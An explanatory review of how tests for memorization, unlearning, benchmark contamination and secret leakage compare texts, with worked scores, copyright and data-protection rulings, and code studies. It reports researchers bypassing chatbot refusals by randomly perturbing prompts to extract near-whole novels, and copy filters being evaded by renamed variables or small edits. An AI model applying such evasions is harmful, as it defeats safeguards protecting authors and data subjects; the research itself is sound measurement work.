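# Exact-match and meaning-based criteria in tests for memorization, unlearning, contamination and leakage

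## What the four tests ask and how they compare text

A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large collection of text and writes text piece by piece. Researchers use four kinds of test to find out whether particular content is present in a model, its training text or its output. A memorization test checks whether the model can reproduce passages of its training text. An unlearning test checks whether the model still has knowledge that developers have tried to remove. A contamination test checks whether exam questions ended up in the training text, and a leakage test checks whether the model reveals secrets to people who should not have them.

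All four tests check whether two texts match, using a rule or program called the comparator. Most comparators in use work on strings, which are sequences of characters or words, so they can miss the same content when it is paraphrased, translated or encoded. They can also report a match where the content differs.

### How a model learns and writes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Meta's first Llama models). The text a model learns from is its training data. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that at each position in that text the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single-token probabilities. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, points out that in theory a model would do best at this task by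 memorizing the next token after every possible beginning. The amount of training data keeps models far from that optimum, but they still memorize some passages.

A language model continues a prompt one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

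The decoding rule alone can change a test result, and may be why a result is negative. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, prompted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so a greedy test with an exact comparator would record no memorization. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the model had a probability of 0.1431 of writing Fitzgerald's exact words, or about one attempt in seven. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite work in which randomized decoding nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

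### What each test compares

For a memorization test, the tester splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and compares its continuation with the second. The standard version is called discoverable extraction. Savine fine-tuned a Llama 2 model, or trained it further on a small specialized collection, using reports of drug side effects. One sentence from the reports served as a canary, a marker that is easy to recognize when it reappears. Its first half mentions two cases of serotonin syndrome, and its second half names the drugs the patients took together. If the model completes the sentence in the original words, testers conclude that its weights hold the sentence, because the model would be unlikely to produce those words by chance. This matters when the passage is somebody's medical record or a page of a copyrighted novel.

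An unlearning test starts from a forget set, the facts or documents that the developer wants removed from the model. In TOFU, a standard test of this kind, researchers first teach a model facts about 200 fictional authors, then apply a removal method to some of the authors, and then ask the model questions about them, such as where one was born. The tester compares each answer with a reference answer, and a match means that the fact is still in the model. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the goal as a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. A model never trained on facts about an author will often guess, so a successfully treated model may also guess instead of giving no answer.

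The basic contamination test compares an exam with a body of training text, so it doesn't require a model. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have used to test nearly every recent model, has a question about what happens when a company extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this question, with all four options and the correct answer, on a web page in a 2025 crawl of the internet. A model trained on that crawl may have seen the answer, so its score on the question could reflect recall more than reasoning.

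In a leakage test, the tester puts a secret where the model can read it, such as an access code in the model's instructions, and lets someone who isn't allowed to know it talk to the model. The tester then searches the replies for the code and counts a match as a disclosure.

When any of the four tests misses a match, the result looks like good news. The model appears to have memorized nothing, unlearning appears to have worked, the benchmark appears uncontaminated, or the secret appears safe, so nobody has much reason to check again.

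### The string comparators

In the formulas below, r is the reference text, g is the text under test, and the bars in |r| stand for length.

**Exact match**, the simplest comparator, gives 1 if g = r and 0 otherwise. Many tests apply it to a run of tokens of fixed length, such as the 50 tokens that follow a prompt. A test has a verbatim criterion if it requires an identical string or run.

**Longest common substring** is the longest unbroken run that occurs in both texts. Savine divides it by the length of the shorter text and counts a match when the result reaches a chosen threshold:

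longest common run / min(|g|, |r|)

**N-gram overlap** uses many short runs in place of one long one. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words, and the overlap is a share:

n-grams of r that also occur in g / all n-grams of r

Contamination searches calculate a similar share against a whole corpus. Xu and colleagues take the 50-character stretch starting at each word of a test question and calculate the fraction of these stretches that occur anywhere in the corpus. They label a question dirty if the fraction is 80% or more and clean if it is below 20%.

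**Edit distance** measures how much work it takes to turn one text into the other. The usual form, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that does it. Hamming distance allows substitutions only, so a single extra word near the start can throw every later position out of line. Because long texts collect more edits than short ones, testers normalize the distance, commonly like this:

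normalized edit distance = Levenshtein(g, r) / max(|g|, |r|)

One minus this number is the edit similarity. A test that tolerates small edits of this sort has a near-verbatim criterion.

**BLEU** comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced it in 2002. It starts from precision, the share of the n-grams in g that also occur in r. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference. Without that limit, a "translation" consisting of "the" seven times would have perfect precision against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the precision is 2/7. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions p₁ to p₄, for runs of one to four words, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

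BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if g is longer than r, and e^(1 − |r|/|g|) otherwise, so very short outputs lose points. Papineni and colleagues designed the score to be averaged over a test corpus and warned that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgments, but memorization tests use it on individual passages. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) counts a continuation as memorized when its BLEU score exceeds 0.75. Ippolito and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at examples, and cautioned that it could both overcount and undercount memorization.

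**ROUGE-L recall** is the usual score in unlearning tests. Lin, in *ROUGE*, a 2004 package for grading automatic summaries, based it on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L recall = longest common subsequence(g, r) / |r|

Against the reference "police killed the gunman", Lin's example "police kill the gunman" scores 3/4. "The gunman kill police" still scores 2/4, even though it reverses who killed whom. Ren and colleagues explain that unlearning tests usually leave out precision (the same count divided by the length of g) because a model's answer tends to contain extra words, which should not affect the result. Some benchmarks nevertheless use F1, which combines recall and precision.

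Other comparators are meant to measure meaning, though they also make mistakes. A test that uses one has a semantic criterion. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and two texts count as similar when the angle between their lists is small. An entailment model is a classifier that decides whether one text follows logically from another. An LLM judge is a language model that is given both texts and asked a question, such as whether they state the same fact.

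### One access code, four outputs

Suppose that the secret is the sentence "The access code for the north gate is 4417", nine words long. A model might give it away as "To open the north gate, enter 4417", or in French, as "Le code d'accès du portail nord est 4417". It might also print the sentence in Base64, a common encoding that turns text into one unbroken string of letters and digits. Or it might repeat the sentence with the wrong number, 4471, and so disclose nothing that opens the gate. Exact match gives 0 for all four outputs. The other comparators, with words as the unit and without regard to capitals or punctuation, give these scores:

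| Output | Discloses the code? | Longest common run | Two-word overlap | Edit similarity | BLEU | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To open the north gate, enter 4417" | Yes | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Same sentence ending in 4471 | No | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| French translation | Yes | 0.13 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Base64 copy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ROUGE-L column is easy to check by hand. The English paraphrase shares "the north gate" and "4417" with the reference, in that order, so it matches 4 of 9 words. The sentence with the wrong number differs in one word, so it matches 8 of 9. The French sentence shares only "code" and "4417" with the reference, so it matches 2 of 9.

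Three of the four outputs disclose the code, but the fourth, a harmless sentence, scores highest in every column. Changing the ROUGE-L threshold does not help, because a threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase (0.44 or less) also flags the harmless sentence, and one high enough to clear the harmless sentence misses all three disclosures. This happens because eight of the nine words only surround the code, and the comparator gives each of them as much weight as the code itself.

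Searching the outputs for "4417" alone is a cruder string test, but it does better here. It catches the paraphrase and the translation and rejects 4471, but it misses the Base64 copy and would also miss "four four one seven". So string matching can work when the content is a short, distinctive string that the model is unlikely to encode or spell out.

Similar errors occur in real tests. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) measures ROUGE-L on TOFU questions about authors in the forget set. A model that had learned about those authors scored 0.93. One that had never seen them still scored 0.40, because wrong answers tend to share the right answer's sentence structure. The paper also shows the opposite error, in which correct answers about other authors score low because the model phrased them differently.

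High scores can be just as ambiguous. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) gives the example of a model that reproduces a woman's name, address and phone number with one word of the street name changed. Exact match does not flag this output, while its BLEU score is about 0.85, almost the same as that of the harmless gate sentence, even though it reveals the real phone number. Even an identical string can mislead if it is short enough. Xu and colleagues found the exam question "Where do you buy vegetables?" word for word in dialogue unrelated to the exam.

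### Why string matching became the default

The main reason is that each run of a string score takes almost no time or money. BLEU and ROUGE were both substitutes for human graders. Papineni and colleagues complained that human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, and Lin estimated that even a simple manual grading of the summaries at one yearly conference would take more than 3,000 hours.

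Exact matching saves more computation as the search grows. Xu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of text that lets a program count occurrences of a short string within 0.4 seconds, and of a 1,000-character string within about 25 seconds in the slower case they report. The program counts only identical strings, with the same capitalization. Exact matching also reduces the computation needed to test model outputs. Cooper and colleagues can calculate the probability that a model writes one exact continuation in a single pass through the model. If the test also accepts continuations with up to two of 50 tokens replaced, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than a trillion of them.

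String scores are also reproducible. The same two texts, prepared in the same way, always give the same number, and the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. An exact match on a long passage is also very hard to dispute. Ippolito and colleagues wrote their paper to show how much verbatim definitions miss, but they still recommend them as an efficient test for "obvious and undeniable memorization".

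Habit is probably also why ROUGE remains in use. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) lists TOFU and three other popular unlearning benchmarks that rely on ROUGE, and objects that the score ignores synonyms and paraphrases. But researchers with a new removal method still want results they can compare with earlier ones. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) again scored greedy answers with ROUGE-L, using recall on TOFU and F1 on a second benchmark, MUSE, because that is how each benchmark defines its score. The choice between recall and F1 is enough to change the result. For example, the English paraphrase of the gate code gets 0.44 by recall and 0.50 by F1.

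## Deciding what has to count as the same content

The correct verdict in the access code example depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model never reveals the code, the French translation is a failure and the sentence ending in 4471 is harmless. The verdicts are reversed if the claim is that the model never copies the sentence, because only the sentence ending in 4471 is a near-copy. A tester should therefore first write down the claim, then list the changes of form that must not alter the verdict, and only then pick a comparator.

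### What may change under each claim

Tests for literal copying should ignore the fewest differences. A test of whether a model reproduces a novel's prose should disregard capitals, spacing and line breaks, and perhaps an occasional changed word, but it shouldn't count a paraphrase, which is different prose. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *COPYBENCH*, gave models 200 words from a copyrighted novel, compared the continuation with the next 50 words, and counted a copy when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.8. They also tried a semantic similarity measure on this task, but kept ROUGE-L because the two agreed closely.

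Copying a plot is a separate claim, which Chen and colleagues gave its own test. They gave models the beginning of a story, based on an event from one of 118 novels, and asked for an original story. GPT-4 had listed about twenty key events for each novel from a study guide's summary, and a smaller language model checked which of them appeared in the new story. More than five matching events counted as copying. For characters, the researchers searched for the novel's character names, excluding any that the prompt had supplied, and more than three matches counted as copying. The name search agreed with human annotators better than the event check did, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement). A plain string search can therefore support a claim about content, although this one would miss a character copied under a new name.

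The two claims can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change to a system. In these tests, literal copying fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while copying of events and characters rose. A decoding method that stops a model from repeating n-grams from protected books reduced literal copying but not copying of events and characters. A developer who tested only for literal copying would have counted both changes as progress.

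For computer code, the harmless changes include changes to variable names, comments, layout and often the programming language. None of these affects functional equivalence, which requires only that two programs give the same outputs on the same inputs. Two programs that sort a list are functionally equivalent even if they use unrelated methods. Functional equivalence is therefore a suitable criterion for the claim that a training set contains a working solution to a test problem, but a claim that somebody copied the program's logic also requires comparing the steps.

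Wording hardly matters when the content is a personal fact. The policy brief *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026) calls verbatim reproduction "neither necessary nor sufficient" for privacy risk. A model can disclose a fact in paraphrase or translation, and it can reproduce a software license that contains no personal information. Even a hint may be enough to expose a fact. *SoK: Semantic Privacy in Large Language Models* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical password containing the birthdate 2000-04-01. The model never prints the date, but its output reveals that the owner likes to combine her birth year with a date in spring. Spring has 92 days, so an attacker who knows the year has only 92 dates to try.

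When developers remove hazardous knowledge, such as the steps for making a toxin, they care about what a person could do with the replies. Their tests therefore have to cover requests in different languages, answers in different formats, and dangerous questions split into several innocent-looking ones. A partial answer can also be a failure if it supplies the one step the person lacked, but instructions with the wrong quantities may be harmless.

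A benchmark score is evidence of general ability only if the model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. For the exam question about extending a credit period from 30 to 60 days, a translated copy in the training data would undermine that evidence much as an exact copy does. A training question about 45 and 90 days is a less clear case, because practicing similar problems is also a way to acquire the ability. Researchers disagree about how much two questions can differ and still count as semantic duplicates.

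What counts as the same content depends on the kind of secret. A password is an exact string, so the list contains only ways of writing that string, such as Base64, spelled-out digits, or spaces between the characters. A secret topic has no exact string, and even a refusal can reveal it. If a company wants to hide that it is negotiating a merger, the reply "I'm not allowed to discuss the merger" reveals the secret, whereas "I'm not allowed to tell you the gate code" is an acceptable refusal.

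### Wording matters in the question and in the scoring

Wording affects a test both when the tester prompts the model or searches the corpus and when the tester scores what comes back. A better comparator fixes problems with wording only in the scoring step.

Suppose that a developer has tried to make a model forget an invented novelist, Mara Lindqvist. One of the facts in the forget set has the reference answer "Her father was a beekeeper". The tester has the original question from the forget set and a reworded one, and two ways of scoring:

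| Question | Model's reply | ROUGE-L recall | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What was the occupation of Mara Lindqvist's father?" | "I have no information about that." | 0 | Fact absent |
| "How did Mara Lindqvist's father earn his money?" | "He kept bees." | 0 | Fact present |

A tester needs both the reworded question and the judge to find the fact. If the tester keeps the original question, the judge can score the answer correctly and the tester will still conclude that the fact is gone. ROUGE-L misses the fact even with the reworded question, because "He kept bees" shares no word with the reference.

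Corpus searches have the same weakness. To save money, a program might send an LLM judge only the pages that share a run of words with an exam question. Even a perfect judge would then miss a translated copy of the question, because the program would never send it.

In memorization tests, the input can determine whether there is any output to score. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to continue well-known books word for word. Two complied. The other two refused at first, so the researchers randomly changed capitals, swapped symbols and shuffled words in the instruction until a version worked. One of these two models then produced nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers note that the effort required may matter legally, since courts may consider whether a simple request is enough to extract a protected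 text.

### What copyright law counts as a copy

US copyright law protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so its criterion lies between matching strings and matching meaning. The basic test, substantial similarity, is whether someone has reproduced a substantial amount of the original expression, though fair use permits some copying even then.

Copyright protects more than the literal text. Chen and colleagues quote a 1930 decision, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, in which the court reasoned that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The court also observed that leaving out more and more of a story's incident produces a series of "patterns of increasing generality". A detailed sequence of scenes is still close to the author's expression, while "two lovers from hostile families" is an idea that anybody may use. The law sets no numerical boundary between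 the two, so a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.8 can show that a passage deserves a lawyer's attention but can't settle whether it infringes. A test for plagiarism doesn't answer the legal question either, because paraphrasing someone's facts without credit may be plagiarism and still be lawful, while a long quotation with full credit may infringe.

Two 2025 US rulings on AI training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, give testers little guidance on how similar an output must be to a book to count as copying. Both judges found that training a language model can be fair use, with limitations. As Ahmed and colleagues note, neither group of authors had shown that the model could output substantial parts of their books.

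Anthropic has since agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with a class of authors and publishers. An appeal over lawyers' fees is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that the judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta on a record without evidence of harm to the market for the books. In June 2026, the authors asked for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). The case was still active before the same judge on October 28, when he took over three later suits against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

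Other judges may not follow either ruling. The defendants in the consolidated New York litigation against OpenAI rely on both, but the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief supporting the plaintiffs that judges shouldn't follow them.

GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI in a German court over the lyrics of nine songs and won most of its case in November 2025. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records that GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song are. The chatbot did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. Its versions of the lyrics were altered, and an exact match on a whole song would have scored zero. The court nevertheless held that comparing the original with the output of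 a simple prompt can prove memorization. It ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*.

The Munich court also held that the memorized lyrics inside the model are themselves a reproduction, even if nobody can find a separate record of them among the weights. Its order on the chatbot's outputs expressly covers altered forms of the lyrics. *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (Hitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed an appeal in early December 2025, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

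The same lower court has repeated its view of memorization. On July 31, 2026, it ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, in a case about six well-known songs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. In the translated judgment (Munich Regional Court I, 2026), the order again covers alterations of the works.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to decide a related case, *Like Company v. Google*. The court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot replies at issue as "partially identical" to a press publisher's web page. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports that the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, concluded on November 3, 2026 that a chatbot's real-time reuse of press articles may infringe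 publishers' rights.

### What erasure of personal data requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data by its content, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and its Article 17 gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have such data erased. Someone's home address is the same information when it is translated into French or paraphrased, so a verbatim test can show that erasure failed but not that it succeeded.

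It is harder to decide whether the information must be absent from the model's weights or only from its outputs. Stout argues that the weights hold probabilities and no retrievable records, and that the risk to privacy arises mainly when the model produces output. On that view, testing the outputs is the right approach. But the Munich court's reasoning about lyrics supports the opposite view, and if data-protection authorities applied it to personal data, a model that stopped mentioning an address might still count as containing it.

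Stout also warns against inferring too much from a match. A model that calls John Doe a lawyer in Chicago may have combined a common name, a common profession and a large city. Even if the statement is true of somebody, that does not show that the model learned it from that person's data.

### Why "the same meaning" has no fixed boundary

Few of the claims are about equivalence, which is one difficulty with replacing all these lists with a single rule that two texts match when they mean the same. The reply "The north gate takes 4417 and the east gate takes 9023" contains more than the secret sentence, so the two don't mean the same, but the reply still discloses the secret. A reply leaks the secret if it implies the secret, whether or not the secret implies the reply. A tester looking for duplicate exam questions will often want the implication to hold in both directions.

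Sameness also comes in degrees. If a model reveals that the gate code begins with 44, it has reduced 10,000 possible codes to 100. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on how many attempts the lock allows. Partial disclosure of a code can be measured by counting the codes that remain possible, but there is no comparable count for a partly copied plot.

Small differences can also add up. Take the nine-word sentence about the gate and replace one word at a time. Each version has an edit similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, to the one before it, yet after nine replacements none of the original words is left. Measures of meaning can drift in the same way:

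1. The north gate opens with 4417.
2. The north gate opens with a four-digit code that begins with 44.
3. The north gate opens with a four-digit code.
4. The north gate has a keypad.

A lenient judge might accept each neighboring pair as equivalent, but the last sentence would not help a burglar. Near-equivalence is not transitive, so A can be close to B, and B to C, without A being close to C. Testers run into this problem when they create each new version of a question by rewriting the previous one, or when they link near-duplicates into groups whose first and last members have little in common. They can avoid it by comparing every version with the original.

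An LLM judge will also give more useful answers if the question includes the purpose of the test. For example, "Could someone who has read only this reply open the gate?" is easier to answer consistently than "Do these two texts mean the same?", and a person can check the answer.

| Claim under test | Changes to ignore | Criterion that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces a passage word for word | Capitals, spacing, line breaks | Verbatim, or near-verbatim if a few changed words should still count |
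| The model copies a novel's plot or characters | Wording, language, new names | Semantic, checked event by event |
| A program copies another's logic | Variable names, comments, layout, programming language | Functional equivalence plus a comparison of the steps |
| The model discloses a personal fact | Wording, language, format | Semantic: could a reader learn the fact about this person? |
| Developers have removed hazardous knowledge | Wording and language of both question and reply, questions split into parts | Semantic: do the replies help with the dangerous task? |
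| A benchmark score reflects general ability | Wording, language, order of the options; changed names and numbers are in dispute | Semantic, with a stated limit on how different a duplicate may be |
| A password stays secret | Encoding, spelled-out characters, added spaces | Verbatim after decoding, plus a check for hints that narrow the guesses |
| A topic stays secret | Any change of wording, including allusions and revealing refusals | Semantic, applied to the whole reply |

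## Testing whether a model has memorized its training text

Testers usually run discoverable extraction on 100 consecutive tokens of training text, split into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. They give the model the prefix and count the passage as memorized if greedy decoding produces the exact suffix. Repeating this with thousands of passages gives a memorization rate, the share that the model completes exactly. Ahmed and colleagues describe this version as standard in both research and the reports that developers publish with new models.

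Fifty tokens are about 38 words of English, and a model is extremely unlikely to produce that much ordinary prose word for word without having memorized it. Some passages are much easier to guess, such as a list of consecutive numbers or the routine opening lines of a program. To screen these out, a tester can give the same prefix to a reference model, one that resembles the target model but has not trained on the passage. A passage counts as counterfactually memorized if the target model completes it and the reference model doesn't. (Matched controls, which a later section covers, work the other way round: the model stays the same and the text changes.)

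The test can also miss memorized text, because a single wrong token makes a passage fail. Suppose a model picks the right next token 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete 50 tokens exactly about 61% of the time, but 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. Requiring an exact match is therefore reasonable for a short suffix but much too strict for a chapter.

Developers train chatbots to answer users, so a chatbot often won't continue a bare fragment of text even when it has memorized what comes next. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot hasn't memorized the text, however the tester compares its output with the original.

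### Allowing small changes

The first step away from exact matching is to count text with small edits as a match. The case for this dates from 2022, when Ippolito and colleagues tested an option in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot that blocked suggestions matching public code. The filter appeared to act on overlaps of about 150 characters. It stopped Copilot from completing the fast inverse square root function from the video game Quake when the prompt was the beginning of the original code. But when they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot completed the function with French names, and the filter let it through. Copilot also produced near-copies from unaltered prompts, with a few changes in capitalization or spacing that were enough to avoid a match.

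GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so the researchers built a stricter one, MemFree decoding. Before the model adds a token, a program checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. If so, the model must choose another token. The program keeps the forbidden runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that was never stored. In the experiments, the Bloom filter held every ten-token run that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection on which the GPT-Neo models were trained.

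The filter kept those runs out of the output, but it allowed close variants. When it blocked the memorized token, a model would insert a spelling error, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then continue with the memorized text. One change in every ten tokens is enough to pass such a filter, and a reader would hardly notice it.

Ippolito and colleagues also measured how much memorization the exact criterion misses when there is no filter. They repeated an earlier extraction experiment using their criterion of a BLEU score above 0.75. The measured memorization rate rose, and in the worst case it doubled. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the BLEU criterion can miss memorized passages and can also count passages that weren't memorized. Some of these false positives are probably lists of numbers, which a model may continue correctly by working out the pattern. Such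 lists made up many of the near-copies that got past MemFree.

### Measuring how much of a book comes out

BLEU and edit distance suit a continuation of 50 tokens, but they are little help when a model writes tens of thousands of words, some copied and some not. For that case, Ahmed and colleagues devised a measure called near-verbatim recall. A program calculates it in three steps:

1. It finds the longest run of words that occurs in both the book and the output, then repeats the search in the text before and after that run.
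2. It joins neighboring runs separated by no more than two words, and discards any block shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and discards any block shorter than 100 words.

The gaps must also be of nearly equal length in the two texts, so that the program doesn't join unrelated passages. The score is then a simple share:

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / all words in the book

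Words inside the gaps don't count as matches, so a changed word reduces the match count by one, whereas an exact test would fail the whole passage. The 100-word minimum excludes stock phrases that a model could produce by chance.

The researchers applied the measure to four commercial models in August and September 2025. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, near-verbatim recall was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. In most of the other experiments, recall was 10% or less. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed from model to model.

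Grok 3's score for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but in a book that long, this is about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. No model could continue even its opening, as one would expect if the other results came from memorization.

Near-verbatim recall misses some copying because the program may not match passages that a model writes in a different order from the book. It also doesn't count retelling. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, although its output follows the book's opening scene closely, with a pale shape moving between the trees and Ser Waymar facing the Others with his sword raised while Will watches. The score is correct as a measure of copied prose, but it doesn't show whether the model copied the story. Ahmed and colleagues noticed borrowed plot elements and character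 names in the unmatched text from all the models, but they didn't measure how common these were.

### Copied events and characters

Chen and colleagues measured this kind of copying with the event and character checks described in the previous section. The table gives the share of outputs that exceeded each threshold.

| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
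| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree decoding | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model exceeded the threshold for copying events more than ten times as often as the threshold for literal copying, so a tester who looked only at literal copying would conclude that the model copies very little. MemFree did not reduce the copying of events and characters. This is as expected, because MemFree filters short runs of tokens, and a model can name Hermione or write about a boy who goes to a school for wizards without repeating any sentence from the novel.

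Training a model to follow instructions had less predictable effects. It reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3 70B. In Mixtral 8x7B, it reduced literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1% but increased event copying from 1.3% to 2.0%. Event copying may have increased because the trained model also wrote more fluent stories, and a coherent story can include more recognizable events.

The event figures are less certain than the literal ones. In a sample checked by human annotators, the automatic event check found 87% of the events they identified, but about a third of the events it reported weren't in the story. Requiring more than five events partly protects against isolated errors. The design also lacked a reference model, which is a larger problem. Each prompt contained the beginning of a scene from the novel, so a model that had never seen the book might predict some of what follows. The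 comparison with and without MemFree is more reliable because both figures came from the same prompts and checker.

### Code that behaves the same

With computer code, a tester can run the programs instead of judging their meaning. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* to look for functional memorization, in which a model reproduces the behavior but not the text of a function in its training data (a named block of code that performs one task). This matters to companies whose code contains valuable rules, such as rules for trading or moderating content, because a competitor could use those rules even with different variable names.

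A function counts as functionally memorized if it meets three conditions:

1. The target model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
2. The BLEU score between the two texts is below 0.75, so a near-verbatim test would miss the copy.
3. A reference model, given the same prompt, does not produce a version that behaves like the original.

The third condition screens out text that a model could produce by generalizing. Any competent model can write a function that sorts a list, so a correct one is not evidence that the function was in the training data.

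A reference model that differs from the target model only in never having seen one function would require a separate training run for every function, so the researchers approximated it with earlier versions of the same model. For OLMo 3, an open model family, the reference was the version saved after the main stage of training, and the target was the version saved after a later stage on a known collection of code. They used a similar method for two older code models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

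They then took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the later training data, in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. A small language model selected those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, until there were 5,000 per data set (fewer for Rust and Go). Each prompt contained the function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the comment explaining what the function does. Both models completed each function by greedy decoding.

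Running the results was the hard part. Real functions depend on other software, read files, call outside services and change objects elsewhere in a program. The researchers assigned an AI coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, to each function. The agent built a working environment with stand-ins for any missing services, wrote ten different inputs, and ran the original and both generated versions on them. Two runs matched only if everything observable was identical, including the returned value, any error, printed text, and changes to files or objects. The score is again a share:

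functional similarity = inputs on which both versions match / all inputs tested

An agent could also get a high score by writing trivial inputs, so the inputs had to meet minimum standards. At least eight had to run successfully on the original, and they had to exercise at least 80% of its lines and produce at least two different results. The agents met these standards for about 90% of functions, while an automated procedure without agents met them for only 12.8%.

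One of the functions contained fixed values for particular cities. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, given the signature and the preceding code, wrote a version with the same values but a completely different structure. Its BLEU score was 0.26, far below the threshold, yet it gave the same output as the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's version matched the original on none. City-specific values are hard to guess, so memorization explains the OLMo model's result much better than coding skill does.

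The share of selected functions that met all three conditions was 1.0–3.4% for the larger OLMo model, 0.7–2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and 0.3–0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder, depending on the language. In the larger OLMo model, Rust and C had the highest rates, and the rates for Java and Go were about half as high. Across the same models and languages, 0.3–1.0% of functions were counterfactually memorized near-verbatim. Functional copying was therefore at least as common as textual copying in the OLMo models, though still rare.

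The two methods found mostly different functions. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged in the larger OLMo model. But 66.9% of the functions that text similarity flagged did not behave like the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate or comments. Running the code does not replace comparing the text, because a near-verbatim copy with a bug in it may still infringe a copyright even though it fails every functional test.

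On C code, the reference version of the larger OLMo model already produced functionally similar completions for 6.3% of functions. Without this baseline to screen for generalization, a tester would have attributed those completions to the later training stage.

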